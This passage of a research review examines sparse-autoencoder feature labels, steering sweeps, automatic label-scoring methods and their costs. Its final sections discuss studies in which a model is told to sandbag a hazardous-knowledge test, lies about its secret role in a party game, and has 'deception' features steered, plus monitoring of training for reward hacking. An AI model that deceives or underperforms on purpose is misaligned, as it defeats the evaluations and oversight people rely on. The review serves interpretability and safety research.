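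Both scores use the same list, which helps explain why few features have two high scores. To score high on both, a feature must be active on certain words and then promote the same words or close relatives, but a language model predicts the next word, which is usually a different one. A feature that is active on "cup of" and promotes "coffee" would have an input score of 0 despite having an obvious trigger. The result therefore shows that one short label rarely covers both the input and the effect. It does not show that output-centric features lack a recognizable input.

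Even among the features with two high scores, one has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model write about "lenses".

The output score is useful for choosing which features to steer. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, leaving out features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The paper's reported improvement of two to three times is larger because it compares the filtered features with an earlier team's lower scores. The filtered average also seems to leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, which would favour the filtered features in the comparison with other methods. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) later found a selection measure that worked better than the output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated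 Feature Selection* (2026) shows that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

### A sweep of the coefficient

A feature's effect may change with steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, therefore ran a parametric sweep, varying the intervention while keeping the prompts the same. The feature they studied, which they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer", came from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The feature's top-activating examples often began with a statement such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions".

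They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 replies to each at five coefficients. The table gives the share of replies with a disclaimer and two measures of whether the text was still normal. Word variety is the proportion of different words in a reply, relative to unsteered replies. An intact reply has reasonable word variety and never repeats a sequence of five words.

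| Coefficient | Disclaimers | Word variety | Intact replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative voice, in sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought and the implications of self-examination". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, adding more of it should not remove them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that disclaimers and contemplation are both effects of the same direction, at different strengths, and that the label describes only one of them.

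The damaged text weakens this conclusion. Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were intact, and most of the others repeated the same phrases. At +1000 none were intact, so the absence of disclaimers there is very weak evidence about the feature. The usual automatic check for broken text looks for a single word or character repeated many times in a row, and it found no problem at +500. Earlier steering studies that relied on such checks may have counted damaged text as a real effect.

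Two other Qwen features show why the check matters. For a feature labelled as about humans creating art, the share of replies with philosophical words rose from 0% at −1000 to 98.6% at +500 and stayed above 90% at +1000. For a feature labelled "metaphysical questions", the share rose to 51.4% at +500, then fell to 1.4% at +1000. But 89% of the replies at +1000 were broken, so the fall isn't good evidence of another change of voice.

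Gemma 2 2B gave much cleaner text. At −200, its word variety was 0.98 of normal and 89% of its replies were intact. Its feature had a similar label, which covered "AI self-disclaimer" and comparisons with humans. At the same setting, the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share that mostly used "we" instead of "I" rose from 5.6% to 100%.

However, the Gemma result is weaker evidence against the label. Subtracting a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, and it did. Adding the feature at +100 or +200 left the disclaimer rate at 97.2%, but the rate had little room to rise. Most of the replies with "we" still contained a disclaimer, so the new voice had only partly replaced the old one. The change to "we" could not be predicted from the label, so the label is incomplete but not wrong.

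We can't tell from the study how common such changes are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied a rule fixed in advance to the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished the model's typical introspective replies from other text. The rule flagged one feature, whose steered text was repeated words separated by commas. It also missed the disclaimer feature, partly because it required steered text to remain fairly predictable to the unsteered model. This requirement favours broken text, because repetition is easier to predict than a real change of voice.

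### Labels from steered text

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested whether steered text would produce a different label. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 either four top-activating replies or twelve replies steered at +500, without saying which kind they were. In both runs on each set, Claude described the top-activating replies as introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, and the steered replies as philosophical contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic".

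The words "any topic" may come from the choice of prompts. The steered replies answered both introspective questions and practical requests, including one for a tomato soup recipe, while the top-activating replies all answered introspective questions. Comparing steered and unsteered replies to the same prompts would have shown what the steering added.

The runs on top-activating replies also didn't produce the original label, although half of those replies opened with a disclaimer. So "AI self-disclaimer" may have been a doubtful description of the feature's inputs even before anyone steered the feature. All the examples came from the model's own replies, and a broader corpus might have led to a third label.

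### Comparison with random directions

A large enough change in any direction can damage a model's text, so a steering effect needs to be compared with the effect of random directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made this comparison for a separate experiment, in which they subtracted the disclaimer feature together with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Subtracting any one of the three at −500 left recipes and other practical instructions readable. Subtracting all three often produced text that was laid out like a recipe but had nonsensical content, under titles such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

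A strict search for made-up codes found them in 7 of 72 texts (9.7%). The researchers then tried 50 random directions, scaled to change the length and angle of the activations by about the same amount. The search flagged 6 of 2,400 texts (0.25%), three of which contained ordinary phrases such as "fiscal year (FY)". Five other sets of three features, unrelated to introspection, produced no such codes in 360 texts.

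On Qwen, the random directions still reduced word variety to 0.65 of normal, compared with 0.56 for the three features, so the choice of direction affected how the text broke more than whether it broke. The difference was larger on Gemma, where adding three features together broke 58% of the practical replies and random directions of the same size broke 1.7%.

None of this tests the contemplative voice. The study reports no results for random directions on the questions about the model itself, so other changes of the same size might also replace disclaimers with something else.

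### Outside the model's normal range

Steering often requires changes far larger than any that occur naturally. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the model's own activations, and that stronger steering risks degrading the text. In the Qwen experiment, the activations averaged about 840 in length while the model wrote its reply, so a coefficient of 1000 added a vector longer than the average activation.

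The coefficients were probably also extreme compared with the features' usual activations. The study's top-ranked feature was about 12 units more active, on average, in the model's typical introspective replies than in practical ones. If its direction has a length of about 1 in the SAE, a coefficient of 500 is roughly 40 times that difference. Negative coefficients raise another problem. An SAE feature's activation can't fall below zero, so subtracting an inactive feature creates a state that the feature never produces by itself.

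Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely produces an internal state that no prompt can reproduce exactly. The number of possible prompts is limited, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Moving one of these points by a steering vector has zero probability of landing exactly on another. But the theorem applies equally to a tiny change that has no visible effect, and it doesn't establish how far the steered state is from the nearest state a prompt can produce. It therefore doesn't show that conclusions drawn from steered states are wrong.

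The shape of the natural range also matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested simple questions such as which day is four days after Monday. Moving the activations in a straight line, which is all a single direction with a single coefficient can do, gave less natural outputs than moving them along a curve fitted to the model's own activations.

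Small coefficients avoid some of these problems but make a negative result hard to interpret. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers correct small changes to the activations. If so, weak steering could have no visible effect even when the feature matters.

Even a clean steering effect doesn't show what the feature normally responds to. Finding out when the "hair" feature is active still requires running text through the model and looking at the activations. A feature that is reliably active on "primary" can keep that label for monitoring, even though steering with it doesn't produce sensible text about anything primary.

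A more natural test would take passages where the feature is already active, set its activation to zero, and measure how the model's predictions change. This would keep the model closer to its normal range than adding hundreds of units to a prompt about soup, and would measure the feature's effect in the contexts where it normally occurs. For the business feature, the test would show whether "war" becomes less likely after "trade" and "bidding".

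## How automatic labels are scored and what better testing costs

Steering a feature or searching for counterexamples takes effort for each label, and public directories hold millions of labels, so most get only an automatic score. A language model, here called the judge, uses the label to predict the feature's activations, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are.

### Three ways to score a label

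Simulation, the method OpenAI used for its GPT-2 XL labels, works token by token. The judge reads the label and a passage, then predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a, over all tokens in the test:

r = cov(a, p) / (sd(a) · sd(p))

The test passages are usually a mixture of the feature's top-activating examples and random text.

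Detection asks for much less. In the version by Paulo and colleagues, the judge sees the label and five passages at a time, and says which ones activate the feature. A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

½ (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

Guessing scores 0.5.

Fuzzing puts marks around some tokens, and the judge assesses whether the marked tokens fit the label. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source pipeline, described an early version in July 2024. It used 70 passages that all activated the feature, 50 with marks on the active tokens and 20 with marks elsewhere. The judge could pass only by distinguishing the active tokens from the others in a passage. Other versions put the wrong marks in passages that don't activate the feature, which makes the test easier because the topic alone may reveal the answer.

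The same label can do well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues report that the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge recognized a marked "is" as such a verb, but nearly every passage contains one, so the label did not help it choose between passages. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to work out which part of the address activated the feature.

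### How a vague label passes

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a case that shows the weakness of random negatives. A feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" still got a high simulation score.

The same thing happens with detection. Suppose the two phrases are equally common among the active passages, one in 500 random inactive passages contains the word "stop", and the judge applies every label perfectly.

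| Label | Negatives are random text | Negatives all contain "stop" in other phrases |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With random negatives, the vague label scores almost as high as the correct one and well above the label that is too narrow. It does no better than guessing when the negatives are harder. Choosing labels by the first column would therefore systematically favor vague ones. Taking all positives from the top of the activation range can also hide errors, as in the legal-threats example.

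Harder negatives can come from text that activates a similar feature. According to Paulo and colleagues, earlier work with such negatives found that a significant fraction of labels did not distinguish between similar features. EleutherAI tried using these negatives in 2024 but kept the results in an appendix, because its method did not fully account for similar features being active on the same text.

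### Scoring well without the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a simple rule that ignored both the label and the text could beat the language models on fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. The software marked only the more strongly active tokens in the positives, but it set the number of marks in the negatives by counting all active tokens, so negatives averaged 3.6 marks and positives 1.9. A rule that was given the number of marks in the negatives and rejected any passage with that many scored 0.969 over 1,001 runs, compared with 0.838 for the language models. A similar rule without that number scored 0.902 on 500 other features, where the language models scored 0.844.

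This doesn't show that the judges were counting marks. When Chen gave the negatives the same pattern of marks as the positives, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, random labels scored 0.51, so that judge must have been using the label. The flaw in the test seems to have had little effect on these scores. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without a shuffled label's score on the same passages, and a judge trained on data with this flaw could learn to count marks.

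Simulation has a related problem, because much of the score can come from separating top passages from random ones, which a vague label about the topic may be enough to do. For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Chen scored a prediction that gave every token in a passage the passage's true average activation. It scored 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions from the labels scored 0.160. Chen recommends reporting the part of the score that comes from differences within passages.

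Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that detection scores stayed fairly consistent when a label was reworded, with a reliability of 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other (1 is perfect), but the reliability of fuzzing scores was only 0.24 and 0.27. SAE design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score, although comparing designs is a main use of these scores. The paper recommends repeating each test with new examples and being cautious if reliability is below 0.5. Its tests were small, which probably explains some of the noise. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature and found that fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than any other score did, with a correlation of 0.69.

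### One label for many features

A label can predict a feature's activations well without distinguishing that feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and a small model, Pythia 70M. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features at 18 places in the two models.

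McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. If N features have labels and label j is used for nⱼ of them, the information is

log₂ N − Σ (nⱼ / N) log₂ nⱼ

For these features, this is 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits mean that someone who knows the label still has the equivalent of about seven features to choose from.

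The 82% is probably too high for features in general. The 15 most common labels all concern singular and plural, or gender, so the researchers had evidently concentrated on a few areas of grammar. Some features also had more detailed notes, such as "algebra contexts", which a longer label could have included. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, but did not test any. Machine-written labels tend to be longer, so exact duplicates may be rarer, but labels with different wording can still fail to distinguish features, as the five coffee labels showed.

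Detection does not reveal a collision, because "plural nouns" could be an accurate label for each of the 101 features. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For each feature, the procedure finds the eight features most often active on the same text and takes four pairs of texts for each of these neighbours. One text in each pair activates only the original feature, and the other activates only the neighbour. The judge estimates from the label how likely each text is to activate the original feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that does activate it gets the higher estimate, so a label that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5.

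This is a good test because it uses the texts on which similar features differ, but nobody has yet reported how real labels do on it. McCann estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as detection, but he seems to count a whole detection score as a single question to the judge. The 32 pairs contain only 64 texts, while the detection score that Paulo and colleagues priced uses 100. Paulo and colleagues' token counts imply that the test would cost about 2.4 times as much as detection, even if the judge saw each text separately with the instructions repeated every time.

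McCann's alternative needs fewer resources. It divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too crude, because it would cut the score of an accurate "plural nouns" label by a factor of 101, and adding a meaningless word to each label would avoid the penalty.

### Finding out what went wrong

A low score doesn't show whether the label is bad or the feature has no clear pattern to describe. *DECODE*, a system from November 2026, helps an expert to decide in three steps:

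1. The expert compares pairs of features with similar directions, looking for a concept that the SAE has split arbitrarily. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but another covered "state". Each had an accurate label, and only the comparison revealed the gap.
2. The expert reads 20 examples of a feature beside labels from three language models, and decides whether the labels fit.
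3. If they don't fit, the expert decides whether the labels missed a pattern in the form of the text, missed a pattern in its content, or had no pattern to find.

A classifier learns from these decisions and sorts the remaining features. With its help, three experts each sorted 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B in about two hours. Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of the features were classed as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy, meaning that their examples had no coherent pattern.

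The noisy share is less certain than the agreement suggests. Each expert personally judged only 16 to 25 features noisy, and the classifiers assigned the other noisy labels. To check the results, one of the system's developers sorted 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 against this check on macro-F1, an average over the five categories in which 1 is perfect. The classifiers' decisions scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The features were unusually hard, which lowers both figures. Counts for rarer problems varied widely between sessions. One expert's session put 70 features in the category for missed form, and another's put 1,187.

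The experts were much better than automatic scores at finding noisy features. A version that relied on the scores identified 10% of them and classified 58% as well explained, while the experts identified 67% to 87% in their sessions. However, a feature that looks noisy in 20 passages may have a pattern that nobody noticed, or a clear effect on the output. One expert wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature responded, but the system doesn't allow this.

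### An audit of 50 labels

In a 2026 audit for SPAR, a research programme in AI alignment, Parkhamchuk and Payne looked for faults in labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's current pipeline. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and wrote a label for each by hand for comparison. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activations, be short, hold up against edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Delphi's labels failed for 19 of the 50 features.

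| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow, which they call a sensitivity failure | 7 | A label listed tokens but missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Missed the feature's role in the output | 7 | A label described the inputs of a feature that anticipates words about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about days and times, where 14 were enough |

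The 38% failure rate comes from a small sample, so the true rate could be from about 26% to 52%. The failures also differ widely in kind. If a label only has to describe when a feature activates, the seven labels that missed an output role may be correct, and the three unclear ones are hard to use but not false. That leaves nine wrong labels, or 18%. For someone who wants to steer the model, the seven missed output roles may be the most serious faults in the table.

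Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these faults, using Claude Haiku 4.5. It could sample from the whole range of activations, write texts to test a label, steer the model, and score its own labels. For example, when a feature seemed to be about video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The feature stayed inactive on them, which pointed to a narrower label about recorded evidence.

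Interpretability experts also wrote labels using Neuronpedia's tools, including text entry and steering. All three methods covered the same 27 features. The similarity score in the table compares the label with passages numerically, without a judge.

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
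| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

(The audit's own summary gives the experts 58%, but that is their detection score, while its figures for the other two are averages.)

### Why the careful labels scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that many features have no clean description, which would limit how well any labelling method can score. Some of their results fit this. For the five features whose activations were most concentrated on one token, the best of the three labels averaged 91.6%, compared with 76.7% for the five most diffuse features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds some support. It reports that 47 of the 50 most important features in a GPT-2 SAE had no match when researchers retrained the SAE. A feature that appears in only one training run may not correspond to anything nameable in the model. But that result comes from about 1% of the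 features, and in Gemma 2 2B, the model in the audit, 87% of the top 50 did have a match. It's more relevant that, across all features and models, a third or more usually had none.

The other explanation, that the scores penalize careful labels, fits the experts' results much better. Delphi's label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A judge that applied the expert's label correctly would still accept every passage with "so far". It would make extra mistakes only on inactive passages with "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in random text. The two labels should therefore have scored about the same, even if the expert was wrong about the extra phrases. The judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, most likely misapplied the longer label. The near-chance scores for 40 features in the 2026 forum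 post may have a similar cause.

The similarity scores support the same conclusion, since the experts came within two points of the other methods when no judge had to apply their labels. Paulo and colleagues found that human and machine labels scored about the same in their tests, so human authorship isn't the problem either. The experts' labels in the audit were unusual because they contained qualifications and described the model's output. A label such as "this feature anticipates the next token being related to applications" is nearly impossible to use in a detection test, because the judge would have to guess what Gemma was about to predict.

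The agent's behaviour also shows what raises a label's score. It rarely steered the model because steering didn't improve its score. In one run, it reworded a label 45 times to gain two percentage points and did no further testing. A simple script that tried several wordings of a label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

The diffuse features may still lack a clean description. Having people or a stronger model apply the same labels to the same passages would be a fairly cheap way to find out how much the judge contributes to the low scores. If the experts' labels then did much better, the low scores would be mostly due to the judge.

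Agents are also evaluated by checking whether they can reproduce a published analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the agent may have memorized the analysis and that the published explanation may be incomplete. A record of each test is more useful than this check for deciding whether to trust a label. InterpAgent, from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), keeps such a record for every hypothesis.

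### What the tests cost

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Part of the saving comes from cheaper models. When every method used Llama 70B, Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection cost about a sixth as much as the fastest form of simulation and a thirtieth as much as the slowest.

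The next table applies published costs to an SAE with 16,384 features. The first five rows are for Llama 70B or a small similarity model. The last row is based on DECODE, where experts took 45 to 56 seconds to assess a label and were paid $70 an hour.

| Task | Per feature | 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|
| Write a label | $0.0002 | $3 |
| Similarity score | $0.0005 | $8 |
| Detection score | $0.006 | $96 |
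| Fuzzing score | $0.007 | $111 |
| Simulation score | $0.04 to $0.19 | $590 to $3,060 |
| Agent that writes its own tests | $0.39 to $1.70 | $6,400 to $27,900 |
| Quick assessment by an expert | $0.88 to $1.09 | $14,300 to $17,800 |

These prices come from different years and will keep changing. At these prices, the agent costs at least 65 times as much per feature as a detection score, and about as much as a quick look by an expert.

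Controlled stimuli have a different kind of cost. All the methods in the table have to be repeated for each feature, but running a text through the model and its SAE gives the activation of every feature at once. The cost of a sweep is therefore

design + number of stimuli × (writing + checking + running)

and the number of features doesn't appear in it. Running is the cheapest part. Karne's 3,600 texts in Serbian, English and Russian come to roughly 130,000 tokens, just over 1% of the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues process before writing any labels. The expensive parts are deciding what to vary and making sure that nothing else varies with it.

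For example, if an expert on $70 an hour spends two minutes checking each of 1,000 texts, the checking costs about $2,300, or 14 cents per feature when spread over 16,384 features. But a sweep over line length helps little in labelling a feature for legal threats. If only 20 features respond to line length, the checking costs about $117 for each feature the sweep helps to label. However, other researchers can reuse the texts on new models, unlike the agent's tests, which are specific to one feature.

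### Testing in tiers

The differences in cost suggest using cheap tests on everything and expensive tests on a few features, as EleutherAI proposed in 2024. For an SAE with 16,384 features, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Every feature.** Write labels from the whole activation range. Run detection with both random and similar negatives, repeat it with new examples, and run it once more with shuffled labels. Add the discrimination score. By the estimates above, this comes to a little over $500.
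2. **Features that someone plans to use.** Have an agent write contrasting pairs of texts and test the feature's effect on the output, and judge the agent by those results instead of its detection score. For 500 features, this costs between about $200 and $850.
3. **Features that support an important claim.** Have a person design and check stimuli that separate the label from its most plausible rivals. If the claim is about what the model writes, also set the feature to zero where it is naturally active and measure the change. This is likely to cost a few thousand dollars for each property.

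The weakest point is the step from the first tier to the second, because people choose features by their labels. If a feature tracks deception but has a label about formal letters, nobody looking for deception will select it for further testing. Testing a random sample of features in the second tier would show how common such errors are. At the agent's prices, testing 300 features would cost about $120 to $510. Even if all 300 labels were sound, up to about 1% of the remaining labels, or roughly 160, could still be wrong.

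The first tier also misses features that are inactive throughout the corpus or depend on long contexts. The third tier tests only the rival labels that someone has thought of. Every tier tests features one at a time, so the procedure would miss a concept spread across many features when none of them deserves the label by itself.

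## How labelling errors reach safety claims

A researcher who wants to know whether a model deceives its users can't read through 65,000 features one by one. The usual shortcut is to search the labels for a word such as "deception", pick some of the results, and then measure when those features are active or steer the model with them. The researcher reports the finding in the labels' words, for example "suppressing deception made the model more honest". An error can enter at every step:

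1. The search misses relevant features that have other labels, and returns irrelevant ones that the labeller described wrongly.
2. The researcher takes a description of text for a description of the model. A feature that is active on stories about liars may deserve the label "deception" and still be inactive when the model lies.
3. Steering tests what the feature does to the output, which most labels don't describe.
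4. The write-up drops the word "labelled", so "features labelled deception" become "deception".

The second error is the easiest to overlook because it can occur even when the label is correct. Two studies from 2025 show how much it can affect safety claims. Both steered Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company that supplied automatic labels and a steering tool.

### Suppressing "deception" and claims of consciousness

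Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding the output back in. They then asked about any experience. In six of seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models, this prompt led to claims of experience in 66% to 100% of trials, while three control prompts led to almost none. (The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, often made such claims without it.)

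To test whether such claims were role-play, they chose features in Llama with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each trial they picked two to four of these at random, either suppressed them all (−0.6 to −0.4 on Goodfire's scale) or amplified them all (+0.4 to +0.6), and then asked the model whether it was conscious.

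| Measure | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be conscious, after the self-referential prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Claims to be conscious, after each of three control prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Answers judged truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 44% | 20% |
| Toxicity of replies to toxic prompts, from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |

The difference in the first row, 48 of 50 trials against 8 of 50, is too large to be explained by chance. Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying role-play should have produced more of them, but it produced fewer. They suggest that the model may be role-playing its denials, and that the features may track honesty in general. They don't conclude that the model is conscious.

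The argument depends entirely on the labels, and the labels may be wrong: amplifying these features may just make the model write about pretence. With the features amplified, it wrote "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and "My words are a fabrication of awareness". A model that describes itself as faking awareness will also deny being conscious, whether or not the denial is honest. This is probably not the whole explanation, because many of the other denials contain no words about pretence.

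The control prompts also count against the idea that denials are role-play. If the model's stock denials depended on these features, suppressing them should have removed at least some of those denials. It removed none in 60 trials. Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is specific to self-reference. One could add that the model has no experience to report without the special prompt, but then its stock denials would be honest.

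The TruthfulQA result is hard to interpret because the reported comparison is between suppression and amplification, not between either one and the unsteered model. If the unsteered model scored above 44%, both interventions lowered its score. The judge was a language model that had to label each answer "truthful" or "deceptive", so it may have labelled some answers deceptive merely because they mentioned deception.

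Another possibility is that suppression weakens a trained habit of denying consciousness. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing a direction associated with refusal makes models report more introspection. Berg and colleagues used violent, sexual and other prohibited prompts to test whether suppression loosens safety training in general. The replies stayed at or near the bottom of the scale, which is good evidence that it does not. Berg and colleagues accept, however, that suppression may still weaken trained denials specifically.

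These controls change the prompt or the topic but not the features. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* shows why unrelated features are also needed as controls. The researchers told the same Llama model to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered it with 15 features from Goodfire's SAE, including one labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". Steering with some features with relevant labels recovered part of the lost accuracy, but so did steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons. The researchers acknowledge that steering may just have added noise that disrupted the instruction.

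No one seems to have directly replicated the consciousness result, but other works repeat it using the wording of the feature labels. *The state of AI consciousness research* describes "self-reports that strengthen when deception is suppressed". *Claude and performative uncertainty* describes Llama as claiming experience when it was "at its least deceptive", but later discusses the possibility that the features may be inaccurate.

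### A lie that "deception" features didn't stop

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similar features control lying, using an adapted party game in which players have secret roles. The model receives a made-up record of earlier rounds and is told that it is the hidden leader of one side. The other players then demand to know which side it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, and the rule against lying has no real penalty. Each of the 38 models was tested in 2 to 30 trials, and all of them lied at least once.

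In a version with teams of snails and slugs, Llama 3.3 70B was the "Slugmaster" but said it was a snail. The researchers tested more than 100 deception-related features, and suppressing them didn't stop the model from lying. One was labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and the model lied whether it was set to −1 or +1. Berg and colleagues had used a feature with the same label, and it was almost certainly the same feature. By contrast, a feature labelled as being about bananas did control whether the model mentioned bananas.

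The team also looked at Google's SAEs for Gemma 2. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples of lying. The only expected feature that was reliably active was labelled "secrecy in interactions". But the game is about secret roles, so that feature might be just as active when a player tells the truth.

DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that automatic labels fail to detect or control strategic lying. This warning is useful but preliminary. They don't report how often the model lied at each steering strength, and the banana comparison is easier than the test of lying. Removing a topic from a reply only requires fewer words about it, but "I am a snail" contains no words about deception to remove.

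### Three explanations

If the features controlled honesty in general, suppressing them should have made lies in the game less common, so the honesty reading does not easily explain both results. The failure in the game has at least three other possible explanations.

The first possible explanation is that the labels are wrong about what the features represent in the model. The features may respond to text about deception, or to something that often accompanies it, rather than to deception itself. This would easily explain the Gemma result, since a lie told in plain words isn't text about deception.

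Alternatively, the features may respond when the model lies but have no role in producing the lie. For example, a feature could respond to a contradiction between the assigned role and the reply without affecting which reply the model gives.

Finally, the steering may have been unsuitable. The main tests in the game seem to have set one feature at a time to −1, while Berg and colleagues combined several and stayed within ±0.6, where they report that steering is most stable. A model may have several ways to produce the same lie, and subtracting a feature that is already inactive doesn't remove anything. When steering pushes Llama 3.3 70B off topic, the model also sometimes breaks off its answer and starts again, so it may partly recover from an intervention.

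Neither study can choose between these explanations, because neither measured what activates the Llama features on controlled text.

### Stimuli that would separate them

A suitable experiment would vary three things independently: whether the model's statement is false, whether the text contains words about deception, and whether the model is playing a character. For example, the model could answer customers for a lamp shop, with instructions that list either two or twelve lamps in stock. The same reply, "We have two left", is true in the first case and false in the second. The conversation also includes a notice about either fraud and cover stories or paint and timber. The model answers either as itself or as a shopkeeper in a play the user requested.

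This gives eight combinations. If a(f, v, r) is the feature's average activation, with f = 1 for a false statement, v = 1 for deception vocabulary and r = 1 for role-play, the effect of falsehood is

F = ¼ Σ [a(1, v, r) − a(0, v, r)]

summed over the four combinations of v and r. The other two effects have the same form. The rival labels then predict different results:

| What the feature tracks | Effect of falsehood | Effect of vocabulary | Effect of role-play |
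|---|---|---|---|
| False statements by the model | Large | None | None |
| Text about deception | None | Large | None |
| Playing a character | None | None | Large |
| False statements outside fiction | Large only without role-play | None | Only when the statement is false |

With 50 scenarios, the experiment needs 400 texts. One run would test every feature in the SAE, whether or not its label mentions deception.

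A false statement isn't necessarily a lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three problems, and each suggests an addition to the lamp shop.

- A prompt may change what the model believes. If the instructions give the wrong stock number, the model can repeat it and be honestly mistaken. A feature for lying should stay inactive here, while a feature for falsehood might not.
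- The behaviour may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. To tell them apart, the experimenter can let the customer see the stock record. A false answer can then no longer mislead anyone, so a strategic liar has no reason to give one.
- It is unclear whether lying in character counts as deception at all. The experiment can't settle this, but it can show whether the feature treats the two cases alike.

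The role-play condition should also be split into two, one for personas and one for story characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compares a model's features when it answers as an assistant, plays a persona and writes a story. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active in all of the persona and story samples and none of the assistant samples. But steering with features for the assistant's own traits changed the personas and not the story characters.

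If a feature passes these tests, steering can show whether it plays a causal role in lying. The experimenter would remove it only where it is active, try several strengths, and compare the result with the effect of removing unrelated features of similar size. If the model still lies, the experimenter can check the method by applying it to a feature already known to change such replies. If that changes the replies but removing the "lying" feature does not, the second explanation, that the "lying" feature has no causal role, becomes much more likely. The model could still have another way to produce the lie, so the experiment should also remove several features together.

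### Labelled features in system cards

Anthropic now uses labelled features in its system cards, the safety-test reports that accompany model releases. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it monitored training with SAE features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. It selected most of these features with an automated pipeline instead of a word search. The pipeline built pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, and used them to identify features.

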